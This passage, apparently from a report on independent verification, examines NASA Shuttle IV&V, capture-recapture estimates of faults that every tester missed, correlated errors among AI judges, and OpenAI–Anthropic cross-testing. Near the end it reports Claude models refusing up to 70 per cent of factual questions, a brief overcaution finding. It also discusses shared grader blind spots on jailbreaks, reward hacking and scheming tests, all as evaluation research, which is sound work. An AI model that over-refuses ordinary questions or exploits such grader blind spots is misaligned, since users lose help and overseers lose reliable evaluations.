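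Chance is unlikely to explain why so few of the errors were in versions written after IV&V began. Only ten of the 22 versions came after that point, but if errors had been equally likely in every version, three or fewer of the 17 would fall in those ten less than 2 per cent of the time. Other differences could explain the result, however. The early versions introduced most of the code, while later ones each changed only about a tenth of it. NASA also made many other safety changes after Challenger, and people had more years to find errors in the older versions. The IV&V contractor may also have raised the earlier count, since ten of its most serious issue reports concerned code written before the contractor started work.

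The comparison covers only Severity 1 errors, so it also leaves out errors that threatened a mission but not the crew. Endeavour's rendezvous fault, which occurred in flight and nearly ended a rescue, was probably one of these.

The record provides limited evidence about using a second tester because the contractor generally did not test the software. It chose its own priorities and had its own analysis tools, but most of its evaluation work consisted of reviewing the developer's tests. Zelkowitz and Rus note in an earlier paper, *The Role of Independent Verification and Validation*, that the IV&V staff worked in the same place as the developers and that the two groups talked formally and informally. This probably helped the analysts understand the software and get problems fixed, but it also gave them more chances to adopt the developers' assumptions.

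### Costs and savings

Zelkowitz and Rus could not put a value on the savings from the Shuttle programme, but they cite Rogers and colleagues (2000), who estimated a return on investment of between 1.3 and 1.8 for IV&V on similar NASA software. Such an estimate depends on what would have happened if the analysts had missed each fault, since the developer might have found it a month later at little cost or it might have destroyed a spacecraft.

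The usual argument that independent verification saves money is that errors become more expensive to correct as a project goes on. In Page's data from one of the earlier satellite projects, the relative cost of correcting an error roughly doubled at each stage, from 0.47 during coding to 1.00 in system testing, 2.31 in acceptance testing and 4.85 in operation. Assuming that half the spending on late testing went on correcting errors, Page calculated that correcting them during coding instead would save about 7.5 per cent of the development cost.

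But the IV&V team alone cost more than twice that, and dealing with it took up developers' time. By Page's reckoning, the investment would therefore pay only if it brought further savings, such as lower maintenance costs. Those savings did not appear. Late errors were expensive, but IV&V did not lead to enough of them being found early. A cost model that assumes early detection would have predicted a much better result.

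The calculation is different for a crewed spacecraft, where one error can cost billions of dollars. Preventing a single accident would pay for centuries of IV&V at the Shuttle's annual rate of spending. The return on IV&V therefore depends almost entirely on the probability of rare disasters, which none of these studies measured.

### Candour, timing and extra scrutiny

There is little evidence on whether IV&V made reporting more candid. The National Research Council worried that the Shuttle developers' emphasis on consensus could stifle individual judgements, but it found no case of this. Air Force officials told it that simply having a capable IV&V team gives developers an incentive to work carefully. Neither observation measures the effect. The best evidence comes from the Shuttle contractor's separate log, which made issues harder to forget when nobody was in a hurry to resolve them.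 In 1999 it still listed 312 open issues, nearly all minor, and some issues stayed open for more than eight years. NASA often delayed minor corrections on purpose, because any change to the code might introduce a new error.

The evidence that IV&V finds errors earlier is stronger. The satellite projects had far fewer requirements errors late in development, the Virginia Tech group with IV&V detected errors earlier, and more than half of the Shuttle issues that led to changes arose before release. This benefit may come more from starting early than from independence, since the developer's own staff could also review requirements before anyone writes code. Finding a fault early also reduces shared misses only if nobody would have found it later.

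The records also show that extra scrutiny finds more faults. The Shuttle contractor found potentially fatal errors in software that had already passed many checks. But NASA sends its analysts to the riskiest projects, where they concentrate on the riskiest parts, so the same effort would probably find fewer serious faults elsewhere. This selection can also make IV&V look worse than it is, since projects with IV&V could fail more often simply because they are more difficult. In every comparison, IV&V brought extra working hours as well as a separate team, so nobody can say how much of the benefit came from the separation.

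### The faults that everyone missed

None of these benefits requires the analysts' misses to be independent of the developer's. To test for independence, researchers would need to compare how often the analysts miss faults that the developer missed with how often they miss faults that the developer found, but the Shuttle records give neither rate.

By 1992 the IV&V team had found 12 Severity 1 errors that the existing checks had missed, but the proportion it failed to find can't be calculated because the total is unknown. An error that everyone misses enters the records only if somebody finds it later or it causes trouble in flight, as Endeavour's did. The National Research Council would have seen the same 12 errors whether the team had missed 20 per cent of a total of 15 or 80 per cent of a total of 60.

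The four errors in how the main and backup programs interacted are the best evidence that the IV&V team and the developers had different blind spots. The team found them at least partly because NASA had asked it to examine that interaction, which neither developer had much reason to do. NASA had thus forced some diversity by assigning different work, and a team inside NASA with the same assignment, skills and tools might have found the same errors.

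The other rate, for faults that the developer found, is missing because the analysts reviewed the developer's error reports as part of their job and had no need to find those faults again. To measure how often both groups miss the same faults, a customer would have to keep their searches separate for a while and then compare the lists.

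## Using overlap between finders to estimate what all of them missed

When two testers search for faults separately and then compare lists, they learn how many faults both found and how many each found alone, but not how many both missed. Biologists have the same problem when they count wild animals, because they never see the ones that avoid their traps. They use a method called capture–recapture, which estimates the whole population from the overlap between two catches. Software engineers have applied it to faults since the 1970s.

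### Estimating the total from two lists

A biologist traps some animals, marks them, releases them and later sets the traps again. If half of the marked animals turn up in the second catch, that catch probably contains about half of the population. In software, the faults on one tester's list take the place of the marked animals. If tester A finds n₁ faults, tester B finds n₂, and m faults are on both lists, the estimated total is

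n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose tester A finds 20 faults, tester B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. B found half of A's faults. If B is just as good at finding the faults that A missed, B's 15 are half of all the faults, so there are 30. The testers found 25 between them (20 + 15 − 10), which leaves an estimated 5 that neither found.

If B is just as good at finding the faults A missed as the faults A found, their misses are independent. The two lists can't show whether this is true, because they give only three counts (10 faults that both found, 10 that only A found and 5 that only B found). The estimate of the fourth, the number that both missed, relies on assuming independence. To check that assumption, someone would need to know of faults that both testers missed, either because they were discovered later or because someone had planted them.

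### How the overlap misleads

Testers who use the same method tend to find the same easy faults, and the large overlap makes it look as if little remains. The difficulty models give the size of the error. Let N be the true number of faults, and let f(i) = 1 − d(i) be the probability that a tester finds fault i. On average n₁ is N × E[fA], n₂ is N × E[fB] and m is N × E[fA fB], so the estimate comes to roughly

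N × E[fA] E[fB] / (E[fA] E[fB] + Cov(dA, dB)).

The same covariance determines how often both testers miss a fault. A positive covariance makes the estimate too low, and a negative one makes it too high.

The table applies this to the earlier invented example, in which one method misses 10 per cent of easy faults and 90 per cent of hard ones, and the opposite method does the reverse. Each tester finds 50 of the 100 faults.

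| Two testers | Faults on both lists | Found between them | Estimated unseen | Actually unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 25 | 75 | 25 | 25 |
| Same method | 41 | 59 | 2 | 41 |
| Opposite methods | 9 | 91 | 187 | 9 |

The formula gives its lowest estimate of remaining faults for the pair that left the most, and its highest for the pair that left the fewest. Real data can be less extreme. With the miss rates from the railway signalling experiment, the formula would estimate that two code checkers had left 8 per cent of the faults, when they would have left 24 per cent. For a checker and a tester, it would estimate 25 per cent, when the true figure was 19 per cent.

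A fault that neither tester could have found has no effect on the estimate. Suppose two laboratories test a chat model only in English and both find the same 12 faults. The formula gives an estimated total of 12, with none missed, no matter how many faults appear only in Welsh.

### Tests on software inspections

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, by Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), describes the early attempts. Eick and colleagues were the first to apply the method to software inspections, in the early 1990s. They had inspectors read design documents separately before meeting to discuss them. Nobody knew how many faults the documents contained, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors thought so. This is weak support, because people who have missed faults can't easily judge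 how many they missed.

Briand and colleagues ran a better test, using data from inspections at NASA's Goddard centre. Six to eight professionals had read each of eight requirements documents, which covered a cash machine, a parking garage and satellite ground software. Each document contained 15 to 29 known faults, which its writers had made while drafting it or developers had discovered later. For each document, Briand and colleagues formed every possible group of two to six inspectors and compared several estimates of the number of faults with the true total.

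Most estimates were too low. With two inspectors, the median error was −45 per cent for the version closest to n₁n₂/m, and −36 and −52 per cent for two alternatives. For a document with 29 faults, these errors would give estimates of 14 to 19. With three inspectors, the same three versions were still 28 to 34 per cent too low. Briand and colleagues considered a typical error above 20 per cent too large to be practical, and concluded that the method needs at least four inspectors. Some other formulas had smaller typical errors but were occasionally far off, and one estimate from three inspectors was 15 times the true number.

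For four or more experienced inspectors, they recommended the jackknife, a formula that allows some faults to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, with k inspectors, it is

faults found + (k − 1)/k × faults that only one inspector found.

A fault that only one tester found was nearly missed by all of them, so a large number of such faults suggests that there are others nobody found. In the invented example with 100 faults and a single method, the jackknife estimates about 68 faults with two testers and 78 with four. Both estimates are better than the basic formula's 61, but still too low.

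Briand and colleagues tried measuring the usual error on past documents and scaling up later estimates to match. This didn't work for teams of two or three inspectors because the error varied too much between documents. With two inspectors, the scaling also multiplied the jackknife's variance by 3.7.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found underestimates in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*. They attributed them to assumptions that software inspections don't fully meet, and improved the results by grouping faults according to how many people had found them. The method can also overestimate. It did so when Runeson and Wohlin applied it to inspections of C programs, apparently because the inspectors had already found nearly all the faults. In *Evaluation of capture recapture models*, which used requirements documents from a course project, estimates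 were too low after one inspection and too high after two.

If several testers have used similar methods, an estimate that many faults remain is a good reason to keep testing, since the true number is probably higher. An estimate that few remain is less useful, because it could mean either that the testers found nearly everything or that they all have the same blind spots.

### Planting faults

In 1972 Harlan Mills proposed a way to estimate the remaining faults with only one tester. Someone plants known faults in the program before testing, and the share of planted faults that the tester finds is used to estimate the share of real faults found. For example, if a tester finds 30 of 40 planted faults and 24 real ones, the program had an estimated 24 × 40 / 30 = 32 real faults, of which 8 remain unfound.

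This works only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. If the tester in the example actually finds half of the real faults, there are 48 of them, and 24 remain instead of 8. Briand and colleagues cite an argument by Musa and others that planted faults are much easier to find than real ones. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code* (2022) makes the same criticism of test collections for automated tools. The planted bugs in these collections are usually small changes to a single instruction, such as reading one position too far along a list.

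Faults from a program's past are more realistic, and the NASA documents contained such faults. But somebody had to find each one, so a collection of past faults leaves out any that everyone has missed so far.

Unlike comparing lists, planting faults can expose a miss shared by all the evaluators. For example, someone could train a chat model to give out a recipe only in Welsh and see whether any evaluator notices, much as researchers have tested auditors on models with planted objectives. But whoever plants the fault must first think of that blind spot.

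### Overlap between automated tools

Static analysers search a program's code for suspicious patterns without running it. *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, by Habib and Pradel, compared several of these tools on real bugs. The tools mostly found different bugs, but they still missed the large majority. As with human testers, a small overlap doesn't mean that a few more tools would find the rest. Variants of the existing detectors could have caught some of the missed bugs. Others were specific to a particular program's purpose and matched no existing pattern, so the overlap between the tools gives no information about them.

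In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten inexpensive AI models could find vulnerabilities, which are faults in code that an attacker could exploit. The AI system of their own company, AISLE, had discovered all 95 vulnerabilities in the test. They told each model which files to examine and ran it four times. The best model found 65 of the 95, and the weakest found 38. All ten missed the same 11, nine of which were in C programs.

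If the models' misses had been independent, the chance of all ten missing a given vulnerability would have been about one in 3,000, and together they would almost certainly have found all 95. Instead, they missed 11, about as many as 2.7 independent models would have missed. This may be partly because they all worked inside the same scanning program, with the same instructions.

Four runs of one model found 12 to 20 more vulnerabilities than a single run did, and splitting the four runs across different models helped more. Among the four best models, four runs of the same model found 60 vulnerabilities on average, and the best model found 65. One run of each of the four models found 68 on average.

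These figures probably overstate the models' ability, because an AI system had already found every vulnerability in the collection. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), three models each made 18 attempts to find six known bugs. They succeeded 5, 1 and 0 times, and at least two of the six bugs were missed by all three models.

AI scanners also report many things that may not be real faults. Tal, Kloos and colleagues ran AI models repeatedly on the same JavaScript code. Of the 158 findings that Claude shared with a conventional analyser, 134 appeared in all five identical runs. But of 161 other findings by the models, 80 appeared in only one of five runs. These 80 may include both false alarms and real faults that are easy to overlook.

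The difference matters because false alarms rarely coincide, so they raise n₁ and n₂ without raising m. In the first example, A reported 20 faults, B reported 15, and 10 were on both lists. If 5 of A's 10 unshared reports and all 5 of B's were false alarms, the real counts are 15 for A and 10 for B. The estimated total is then 15, and the testers have already found all of them.

### How often two parties find the same vulnerability

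A government that discovers a vulnerability can report it to the software's maker or keep it secret and use it for spying. Secrecy is riskier if somebody else is likely to find the same vulnerability. Two studies in 2017 measured how often this happens and reached quite different answers.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart obtained private data on more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of vulnerabilities. They estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of the vulnerabilities in a secret stockpile within a year. According to the security news site CyberScoop, the figure was 0.87 per cent after 90 days and 40 per cent after 14 years.

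*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 records of mostly serious vulnerabilities in four widely used pieces of software. For 12.7 per cent of them, at least two parties had reported the same vulnerability. The rate was 21.9 per cent for Android, 14.0 per cent for Firefox, 10.8 per cent for Chrome and 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic.

Part of the gap comes from what each study counted. Ablon and Bogart's vulnerabilities came from specialists who wanted to exploit them, and probably included fewer easy-to-find ones than the reports software makers receive. Ablon and Bogart also measured how often the public found vulnerabilities that one private group already knew about, whereas Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same vulnerability.

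Both studies must have missed some rediscoveries. According to the blog hboeck, nobody could know Ablon and Bogart's rate without seeing what every other secretive group had found. This is a fair criticism of the rate as a measure of all rediscovery, but the rate can still serve as a rough minimum. Herr and colleagues could count duplicates only until a fix became public, because after that people have little reason to report the same vulnerability. Some software makers don't record duplicates. Two groups found the Heartbleed vulnerability within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records list only one of them. OpenSSL's low rate is based on only two duplicates among 57 records.

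Records can also contain false duplicates. Google tests Chrome by fuzzing, which means feeding it large amounts of junk data to make it crash, and the fuzzing system automatically files reports. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted that they had counted repeated reports from this system, or from the same person, as separate discoveries. Their first correction put Chrome's rediscovery rate between 6 and 9 per cent. After a fuller manual check, the revised paper put it at 10.8 per cent.

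Herr and colleagues counted two parties as independent even if they used the same fuzzer. This makes sense for a government that wants to know who else might know about a vulnerability it is keeping secret, but less sense for estimating what all the parties missed, because two parties with the same fuzzer will probably overlook many of the same faults.

Newer evidence is scarce. In their review *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) still cite the 5.7 per cent estimate, although they found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, wrote in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to a security mailing list that May, that people were reporting perhaps a third of Samba's valid security bugs more than once. Bagnall added that each invalid report so far seemed to be invalid in its own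 way, which fits the idea that false alarms rarely coincide.

A third is much higher than most of the 2017 rates, but it is one person's impression of one project. If the rise is real, it may be because more people are searching, and searching better, in which case fewer faults remain. Or it may be because they are using similar AI models, in which case the overlap is weak evidence about what the models all miss. We can't tell which from the number of duplicates alone.

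### What AI evaluators would have to record

Applying capture–recapture to an AI model would require each evaluator to write down its findings before seeing anyone else's. An evaluator that hears what another has found may look for the same thing, which raises the overlap, or deliberately look elsewhere, which lowers it.

Each entry would need a date and the exact model version, because the method assumes that every evaluator faces the same set of faults. If the developer corrects a fault after the first evaluator reports it, the second can't find it, and the smaller overlap makes the estimate too high.

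The evaluators would also need a common format and a rule for deciding when two findings are the same. HackerOne's *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal* observes that when two security researchers report the same vulnerability, their wording and evidence rarely match. In the NASA inspections, two people had to consolidate the lists because inspectors had noticed the same fault in different places. The problem may be worse for AI models. If one evaluator gets a poison recipe in Welsh and another gets it in Breton, they may have found one fault or two. In the first example, a stricter rule that cut the shared faults from 10 to 5 would raise the estimated total from 30 to 60, and the estimated number unseen from 5 to 30.

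After someone has confirmed which findings are real, researchers can record them in a table with a row for each fault and a column for each evaluator. They should also record which languages, tools and graders each evaluator used. They could then make separate estimates for evaluators who searched the same area, such as non-English prompts. Without that information, they might apply the formula to evaluators who had deliberately divided the work, and the small overlap between those evaluators' findings would produce a high estimate of missed faults.

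Even with good records, there is no overlap to measure if every evaluator reports finding no faults. The customer would then need planted faults to judge how far to trust the clean reports.

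## Measured correlation among AI models used as graders

An AI evaluator may collect thousands of replies, too many for people to read, so another AI model, called a judge, often decides which ones are failures. Two evaluators with different staff and prompts can therefore share an oracle, or use oracles that make the same mistakes. In health care, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 36 of 49 studies used judges from OpenAI's GPT family, and 27 used only that family. In safety testing, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six published methods for deciding whether a model has given a harmful answer, five of which rely on language models.

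Some evaluators check a judge by comparing it with other judges. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), three judges agreed 89 per cent of the time on whether answers were correct, and the paper cites this as confirmation that its evaluation is reliable. But judges also agree when they make the same mistake, so researchers need items with known answers to measure how often judges are right when they agree.

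### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, mostly using their answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one set of 71 models, which answered questions with three wrong options each, wrong answers matched 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. Another set of 349 models answered questions that mostly had ten options. Their wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices.

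This measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not show how often two models err together. It matters when a judge grades an answer by comparing it with the judge's own answer, because identical wrong answers then go unnoticed, as in back-to-back testing. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found a related bias when judges compare two answers. Judges from all four model families it tested favoured their own family's work.

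Kim and colleagues also estimated what makes two models' wrong answers match. In the larger set, sharing a developer raised the rate of matching wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. In the smaller set, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. They estimated that two models of average accuracy from different companies would match on 60 per cent of the questions both got wrong, and that two models each one standard deviation more accurate would match on about 74 per cent. An evaluator who picks the most accurate judge from each of several companies may therefore get judges that make similar mistakes.

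Some of this agreement may arise because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even people who had never met would match more often than random choice predicts. Also, if the answer key is wrong, accurate models will tend to choose the option that is really correct, and the researchers will count this as a shared mistake. Such errors would exaggerate the correlation most for the best models.

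### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often nine AI judges from seven model families err on the same items. In two of the three datasets, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In the third, it chooses the more plausible of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

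Kohli recorded each judge's errors as 1 and correct answers as 0, then calculated the correlation φ between the two lists for each pair of judges. φ is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. In the first dataset, φ averaged 0.391 over the 36 pairs.

A formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of judges. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average error of k judges has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ) / k. The average for n independent judges has variance σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives

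n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here, so even a hundred judges with the same average correlation would be worth fewer than three independent ones. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges on the same three datasets and got between 1.97 and 2.23, about the same as Kohli got with nine.

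| Dataset | Effective number, nine judges | Effective number, ten human labels | Panel's majority vote correct | Best single judge correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (implication) | 2.18 | 5.79 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI (implication) | 2.35 | 4.78 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (explanation) | 2.48 | 4.03 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Earlier sections calculated the effective number differently, from the chance that every tester misses the same fault. The same calculation is possible for Kohli's first dataset, where the judges erred on 32 per cent of items on average and all nine erred on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have erred on about one item in 25,000. About 2.6 independent judges would all err together as often as these nine did, so the two methods give similar answers here.

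All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. They gave the same wrong label on 29 of these and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22. In total, they were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of those. A person who reviewed every disagreement could have caught the 22 errors on which the judges split, but would have had to read 681 items.

Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference to the effective number, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Using models from different companies did not help much either. Pairs from the same family were only slightly more correlated than other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When coding agents repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment, most of the programs with identical failures also came from different agent systems.

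People seem to be less correlated than the models. The figures for human labels imply an average φ between 0.08 and 0.16. However, Kohli simulated human panels by drawing at random from the 100 labels for each item, which assumes that people's labels for a given item are independent. Real annotators who all misread the same instructions could be more correlated than this.

The models mostly get different items wrong from the ones people find hard. Kohli simulated judges whose errors depended on how much people disagreed about an item but were otherwise independent. Their majority vote was right about 94 per cent of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real panel's. In the terms of the difficulty models, language models seem to have their own difficulty function, which human disagreement predicts poorly.

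### What an average correlation leaves out

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) split each judge's error into a part shared by all the judges and a part specific to that judge. Averaging the scores of J judges divides the variance of their separate errors by J but does not reduce the shared error. Disagreement between judges reveals only the separate errors. They proved that nobody can detect the shared error from the scores alone, because judges who all overrate a reply by the same amount give the same scores as accurate judges reading a better reply. Capture–recapture has the same limitation.

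Knowing the right answers makes it possible to measure the correlation, but the average correlation still does not determine how often all the judges are wrong together. Afrin and Shihab cite Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, for this point. Chen proved that two panels of three or more models can have identical error rates and identical correlations between every pair, yet differ in how often all their members fail. In this invented example, two panels of three judges grade 100 items. In both, each judge is wrong on 20 items and each pair is wrong together on 8.

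| Items out of 100 | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one judge wrong | 36 | 12 |
| Exactly two judges wrong | 0 | 24 |
| All three judges wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Majority vote wrong | 8 | 24 |

Every pair of judges has a correlation of 0.25, so the formula gives both panels an effective number of 2. The second panel is better if one judge's objection is enough to expose a fault, because it never misses one. But if the majority decides, it is wrong three times as often as the first.

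Chen then tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3 per cent. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere between 3 and 8 per cent.

The format of the questions made a larger difference. Chen gave models 79 science questions in two forms. At least one model got each question right when it was multiple choice, but there were ten that no model got right when the models had to write their own answers. This is likely in part because, with many models and few options, at least one model will often be right by luck. The same applies to judges that can answer only "safe" or "unsafe". A large panel may rarely be unanimously wrong, but a single correct objection could be a guess, and an evaluator who acted on every such objection would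 face many false alarms.

### Contested labels and old models

Kohli's datasets include items on which people were divided. If 55 out of 100 people chose one label and all nine judges chose the other, Kohli would count nine errors, even though 45 people agreed with the judges. Two of the judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, were also about two years old at the time of the study. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) lists their release dates as May and July 2024.

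Contested labels explain only a little of the correlation. On the 179 items in the first dataset where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the effective number rose to just 2.67. Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers and the right choice is usually much clearer. The panel was right 93 per cent of the time, but its effective number was only 1.99.

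Newer models were more correlated still. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench items. The three were right 92 per cent of the time on average, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, making them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues also made ten judges by giving each of five small, freely downloadable models two prompts. These judges were right only 63 per cent of the time, but their average correlation was 0.18.

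Wrong labels could account for some of this gap. Suppose three judges err independently and each appears to be wrong 8 per cent of the time, but 3 per cent of the labels are wrong. The judges will usually be right on the mislabelled items, so they will be marked wrong together, and the measured correlation will be about 0.3. If 5 per cent of the labels were wrong, it would be about 0.56, the figure that Hossain and colleagues found. They checked for this by reversing some labels at random, and the correlation barely changed. But they used the ten weaker judges, which made so many errors of their own that a few bad labels had little effect on the result. A more informative check would be to have people re-examine the items where all three of the strongest judges disagreed with the label.

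*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) raises a similar possibility. Its language-model judges repeated a smaller model's confident errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 were expected. One explanation it offers is that the labels didn't match the written grading criteria, so any model following the criteria closely would reach the same "wrong" verdict.

### When a panel still helps

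In Kohli's study, the best single judge roughly matched the panel on one dataset and beat it on the other two. But Kohli identified the best judge using the correct answers, which an evaluator without labelled examples cannot do. The average judge was right on 67.5 per cent of the first dataset, so the panel was 4.5 percentage points better than a judge picked at random. Kohli uses the same distinction between the best judge and the average one to explain an earlier study by Verga and colleagues, in which panels of smaller models outperformed single large judges. Afrin and Shihab also found a modest gain when judges chose among candidate solutions to mathematics problems. A panel of five picked a correct solution about 3 percentage points more often than single judges did on average.

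Adding weaker judges can make a panel more diverse. Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, which raised the effective number on RewardBench from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the majority vote improved only from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent, and three leading models from different companies did better without the others, at 93.3 per cent. The effective number does not measure accuracy. A judge that chose at random would make errors unrelated to those of the other judges, so adding it to those three models would raise their effective number from 1.4 to 2.2 without contributing any information.

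The evidence is better for replacing judges that duplicate each other. Li and colleagues swapped at most two members of panels of five or seven, usually removing a strong judge whose errors overlapped with the others' and adding a less accurate one. This made the panels more diverse and raised their accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, although finding the right swaps required labelled items. Chen found that three models of similar quality answered correctly about 2.7 percentage points more often than three attempts by the best model. As in the experiments with human testers, using a different method improved results more than repeating the same one, but the gain was small.

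### Safety and agent evaluations

Most of these tests concern language puzzles or general preferences, and there is less evidence on safety grading. Hossain and colleagues gave their three leading judges 300 pairs of answers from a safety-training dataset. The judges matched the human preference 71 per cent of the time on average, and their errors had a 0.60 correlation. Their majority vote matched it 68 per cent of the time, less often than the average judge. The human labels in this dataset are probably more contested than RewardBench's, so the correlation may partly reflect reasonable disagreement with the labellers.

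*The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) describes a clearer case of graders making the same error. Every small grader tested under-reported cases in which a model had complied with a harmful request, while larger judges and human annotators found many such cases. Evaluators who each chose a different small grader to save money could therefore all have reported that the model was safe.

Even a carefully chosen panel makes many errors. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry group's safety test, the developers compared several combinations of judges and chose one that passed 16.4 per cent of hazardous replies as safe. How many faults these errors hide depends on whether they are random. If the panel overlooked hazardous replies at random, an evaluator who triggered the same fault ten times would almost certainly see at least one reply flagged. But according to the benchmark's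 report, replies in unusual formats are harder for both people and models to grade. If a fault always produces replies of a kind the panel cannot recognise as hazardous, more prompts will not expose it.

Judges do not always err together on safety questions. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six models to grade replies against several safety criteria. The judges were fairly consistent on violence and other obvious harms, but differed widely on advice in regulated fields such as finance. One judge rated most of that advice unsafe on the grounds that an AI model should not give it at all. The researchers had no correct labels, so they could not calculate error correlations, but their result suggests that some disagreements are about what "safe" means, which a clearer specification might resolve.

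Judges struggle with the same material when they grade agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of three judges that graded web-browsing agents. The judges recognised between 84 and 88 per cent of the successes on the shortest third of the agents' runs, but only between 18 and 48 per cent on the longest third. These errors are successes marked as failures rather than failures the judges missed, but all three judges got much worse on the same runs. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy here either. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a judge gave the same verdict 98 per cent of the time when asked again, but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring only 56 per cent of the time.

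The misses may also become more common as agents improve. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared three judges' verdicts on coding agents' work with the results of running the software's tests. All three accepted more of the failed work when it came from more capable agents, even after Li allowed for differences between tasks. The same pattern appeared in a second set of agents working on the same 250 tasks. Li did not establish the cause, but a capable agent's failed attempt may look more like a correct solution to any judge that reads the code without running it.

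## What separate organisations have found when testing the same AI model

Organisations that test the same AI model can use different prompts, tools and experts as well as different judges, so they may miss fewer of the same faults than the judges did. Checking this would require a list of the faults that each organisation found in one model. OpenAI's accounts of tests by other organisations describe results by topic instead of listing faults. Experiments in which researchers planted the faults themselves provide more information about misses.

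### Two companies test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public interface and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed about one large weakness. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies found that models that reason before answering resisted jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. OpenAI had already published this about its own models. It also said that the problems Anthropic found in them, such as cooperating with misuse, generally matched its existing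 research priorities. This confirmation is useful, but any two competent testers would probably both find large weaknesses.

Anthropic also tested some situations that OpenAI considered less conventional, including whistleblowing and conversations about spirituality. OpenAI valued these tests because they gave it more confidence that its models behaved well outside the areas it usually examined. Anthropic's tests added coverage, but OpenAI mostly reported reassurance rather than new faults.

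OpenAI's good results for Claude are harder to interpret, because OpenAI had designed many of its tests around its own models. One test measured whether a model keeps to its operator's instructions when a user pushes against them. OpenAI took conversations that people had found caused trouble for particular models and replayed them to the others. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did slightly better than OpenAI's o3. But as OpenAI acknowledged, other models may have weaknesses that these conversations don't test. An organisation that reuses tests built for one model will probably miss faults specific to another.

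OpenAI designed the 13 scenarios that test for scheming, in which a model deceives people or secretly works against their wishes, with Apollo Research. Apollo is an outside organisation that also assesses OpenAI's models. If both organisations used these scenarios on a new model, both would miss any kind of scheming that the scenarios don't provoke.

OpenAI's automatic grader also made mistakes. In one set of jailbreak tests, it scored the Claude models slightly below OpenAI's reasoning models. After reading many of the replies, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the difference came from the grader, which tended to mark safe replies as failures when the model declined indirectly. The errors affected every model but were more common for Claude, perhaps because OpenAI had developed the grader on its own models' replies. A grader that misjudges replies in an unfamiliar style could also miss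 real failures.

Some findings depended on what counted as a failure. On tests of factual knowledge, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI considered a refusal better than a wrong answer, but thought so many refusals made the models less useful. A developer that put more weight on caution might have recorded the same behaviour as a success. A second organisation can therefore expose a fault in the specification just by having a different view of what a model is for.

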